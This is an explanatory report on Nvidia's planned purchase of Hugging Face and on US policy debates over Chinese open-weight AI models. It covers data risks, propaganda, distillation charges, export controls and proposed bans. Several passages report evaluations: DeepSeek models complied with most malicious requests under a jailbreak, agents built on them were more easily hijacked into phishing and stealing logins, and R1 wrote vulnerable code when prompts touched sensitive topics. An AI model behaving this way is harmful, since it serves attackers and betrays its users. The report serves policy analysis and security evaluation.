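Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million, and concludes that Nvidia is paying mainly for the company's position at the centre of open AI. Nvidia benefits when more organisations run their own models, because many of them buy its chips. Some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors, because AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all invested in Hugging Face's last funding round (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, 2026).

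Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the Hub would stay open to the whole AI industry, continue to let users choose which models to upload and download, keep supporting other companies' chips, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's computing power. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) found the first three promises in Nvidia's filing with the American financial regulator, but the fourth only in Huang's announcement. The promises can't be tested until the sale closes, which the companies expect in the first half of 2027. Nvidia has also warned that government restrictions on Chinese models could hurt the business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

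Huang, a prominent supporter of open models, resigned on 11 November. Delangue called it a sad day, and Begeek's *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026) reports new doubts about whether Nvidia would keep its commitments. Delangue responded by reaffirming his commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, when the purchase was still incomplete.

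## US government concerns about Chinese open models

Officials and lawmakers in Washington worry mainly that Chinese models send Americans' data to China, repeat Chinese state propaganda, are easy to misuse or hijack, make American companies dependent on Chinese suppliers, and owe much of their quality to copying American models. These concerns need different remedies. For example, running an open-weight model on an American server removes most of the data risk but does not change the model's answers about Tiananmen Square.

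### Data sent to China

In a 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the company sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. The committee called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop.

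The finding concerns DeepSeek's own service, and a company that downloads the weights from the Hub and runs them itself does not have to send DeepSeek anything. Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Two House committees that investigated Airbnb's use of the models accepted that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology expert Samm Sacks also says that what matters is who owns and operates the server. The data risk is a good reason to keep government staff off DeepSeek's app, but it does little to justify removing the weights from the Hub.

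### Propaganda and weak security

The Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for bypassing safety training), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely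 than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Hosting the model on a company's own server does not remove the hijacking risk, because an agent there can do the same things.

The jailbreak comparison is less informative. Three of the four American models were closed, and anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. CAISI's claim about cost is also selective. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, but that does not show that DeepSeek was expensive compared with American models overall. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to declare that "American AI dominates", so CAISI was testing foreign products for a department that openly promotes their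 American competitors. However, these problems do not explain the twelvefold difference in hijacking.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, counts five reports on Chinese models since January 2025 from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It says that each new model has followed Chinese Communist Party positions more closely than the last. In the summer of 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.

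In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek furthest behind in cyber tasks and software engineering, but a year later the US government was worried that Chinese models had become too good at hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has identified a Zhipu model as the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. In September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

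Banning American companies from using these models would do little to reduce that danger, because attackers can download the weights anywhere. The committee cites public reports that a DeepSeek model powered the hacking tool used in a series of breaches at South Korean financial institutions in the autumn. It also says removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would take only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

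The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. The cause could be sabotage or an unintended side effect of training the model to censor itself.

A derivative can inherit such a flaw under a new name, which matters more now that so many models are derived from Qwen. Developers can fine-tune a model to correct biased answers they know about, but a flaw nobody has found is hard to correct. Some models on the Hub have tags that identify their base model, but these tags are not carried over when a model is built into a finished product.

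### Dependence on Chinese suppliers

The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published their joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

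DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months. But neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, IANS reports. If Alibaba stopped releasing models tomorrow, Airbnb could keep using the ones it has. It would lose access to the next version, which matters in a field where models become outdated within months, but that would be a smaller problem than having to remove equipment from a phone network.

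The terms for future models may also get worse. Under Kimi K3's licence, companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Beijing is moving towards a system in which developers freely release basic capabilities, submit frontier ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive models in China. American companies that rely on free Chinese releases could therefore lose access to the best ones even if Washington does nothing.

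*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives away the weights to sell the products and services around them. The House report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a similar strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This concern is reasonable for countries that buy Chinese cloud services along with the models, but it applies less to Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American servers.

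### The distillation charge

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs often do this with their own models, and US security agencies accept it as legitimate. The agencies object to Chinese companies collecting outputs from American models through proxies and other channels that break the American companies' terms of use.

The Select Committee's 2025 report said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says DeepSeek's well-known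 training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of this data.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but not during the period the advisory gives. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

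In the best-known accusation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. He also said that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes Nathan Lambert, co-author of the ATOM Report, as saying that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" because of the timing.

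The dates support Lambert's argument. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June and soon had to disable it worldwide after a Commerce Department directive on 12 June. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so it could have used Fable 5's outputs late in training, but it had little time to do so. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

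Chinese labs plausibly distil American models on a large scale, but how much this improves their own models is still unclear. American labs can make distillation harder themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards have cut the amount of reasoning text others can extract from Claude by 90 to 99%. If distillation is as important to Chinese labs as the agencies claim and other American labs adopt similar defences, Chinese models should start to fall further behind.

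### Support for American models and limits on government use

The Trump administration supports open models as long as they are American. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan endorsed open models and directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese ones. Two weeks later, Kratsios said that a year earlier Washington had been debating a ban on open-weight models, and he suggested that the administration opposed export controls on them (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025). By September 2026, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

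US restrictions on the models themselves have mainly applied to the government's own use. The Pentagon was among the first to act against DeepSeek in early 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reported that the Select Committee then recommended barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models.

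On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems and stop buying it. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the order became public only in October. According to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), the order also covers technology that other companies develop with DeepSeek's models, and the department did not specify the security threats that prompted the order. China's commerce ministry called the order an abuse of national security to suppress Chinese companies and promised to respond to any substantive harm (Zhang, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, 2026).

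Two proposals in Congress go further:

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek and technology built with it, in civilian agencies | Issued 24 July 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Models from "foreign entities of concern" and software built on them, across the federal government | Introduced 1 October 2026; not law by mid-October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and their derivatives, in the Defense Department | Proposed; not law by mid-October |

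An earlier Senate bill, S. 765, was much narrower. It would have removed only the DeepSeek app and other services provided by DeepSeek's owner, High Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. That would deal with the data risk. Section 1651 also covers models that someone has fine-tuned, distilled, compressed or merged from a restricted one, Zhou explains. A supplier would then need to know the full ancestry of every model in its software, which would be difficult, especially for Qwen's many derivatives.

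None of the three measures would stop an ordinary American company from using Chinese models. But a company that also sells to the government might drop them everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

### What an Entity List entry would change

Exporters need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held off on adding them because it did not want to increase tensions with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). By then the department had not updated the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*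 (2026).

After Kimi K3 came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Zhou found that the government had not listed any Chinese open-model company over distillation by mid-October. In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule as part of a wider clampdown on Chinese labs' access to chips and American models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*.

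Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would affect what it can buy more than what Americans can download. The rules require a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country when a listed company is a party to the transaction (Federal Register, 2025). American companies would therefore need a licence to send DeepSeek goods, software or technology, and the government would probably refuse it (Miami Herald). Americans who download R1, however, are not exporting anything to DeepSeek.

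American export rules also exempt published software and technology. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that this is why a January 2025 rule on AI exports did not control published open weights. The administration later dropped that rule, but the exemption is part of the wider export regulations.

Zhipu's case is the best guide to what would happen to DeepSeek's models if DeepSeek were added to the Entity List. Zhipu is already listed, yet its weights are still public, and Hugging Face itself used the company's GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July breach. The Hub could therefore probably keep hosting a listed company's public models. However, Zhipu's case reflects current practice rather than a legal ruling, so it does not settle whether Hugging Face could also give a listed company private storage, paid services or technical help before a release.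 Some of that might involve exporting unpublished software or technology, which would need a licence.

The Commerce Department could use its programme for foreign information technology to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. Just Security notes that the department used these powers against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024 and Chinese connected cars in 2025. Treasury sanctions could be a bigger problem for the Hub than an Entity List entry, because they can prohibit most dealings with a company, including providing services to it.

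Even then, the government could not recall the weights. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish a model, so export controls work only at certain chokepoints. After the June directive, Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. DeepSeek could not turn off R1 in the same way, because copies are on ModelScope, on mirrors and on private machines around the world. If the Hub had to remove R1, American developers could turn to mirrors, as Chinese developers have done since China blocked the Hub. Large companies would be less likely to take the legal risk, so a hosting ban could still reduce commercial use.

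### Restriction or competition

The case for restrictions is strongest where customers cannot judge the risks themselves. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, R1. Its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate such models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* opposes an immediate ban. It proposes that CAISI regularly test Chinese models and publish the results, that NIST turn the results into standards, and that the government then restrict particular models, developers or uses. It estimates that a strong testing programme would cost $60 million a year. It also calls for tighter chip controls and sanctions on companies that distil American models, to make the next Chinese model harder to build.

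*Regulate, Don't Ban* also supports testing but calls for the same rules for American and Chinese models. Companies that accuse a competitor of theft could take the case to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. The Atlantic Council also argues that the new risks do not follow national lines, and cites the Hugging Face breach as an example.

Much of the industry opposes restrictions. A letter against them had 179 signatories, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon signed later. Anthropic did not sign. It opposes a blanket ban on open weights and supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, but it wants measures against distillation by Chinese companies. Both sides have commercial interests, because many American companies build on free Chinese models and Anthropic competes with those models.

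Those who favour competition argue that companies will stop using Chinese models when better American ones are available. Lambert's ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project calls for at least one American lab with more than 10,000 leading AI chips to focus on open models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a diverse group of Chinese developers, which suggests that restricting DeepSeek alone would mostly send users to Qwen or Kimi. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls can buy time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

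The two camps overlap more than the debate suggests. The House report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", and the report finds that no American open model yet offers the price and performance that companies want. New ones are arriving, such as Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters that the start-up Reflection AI released in October. But someone has to pay for free models. Nvidia can recover the cost by selling more chips, and the House report says that Chinese labs sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Most American labs have neither advantage, which is a good argument for publicly funding the kind of lab Lambert wants.

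A strong American open model would reduce dependence on China and give companies an alternative to models trained to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. Attackers could download it too, so it would not reduce the danger of cyberattacks.
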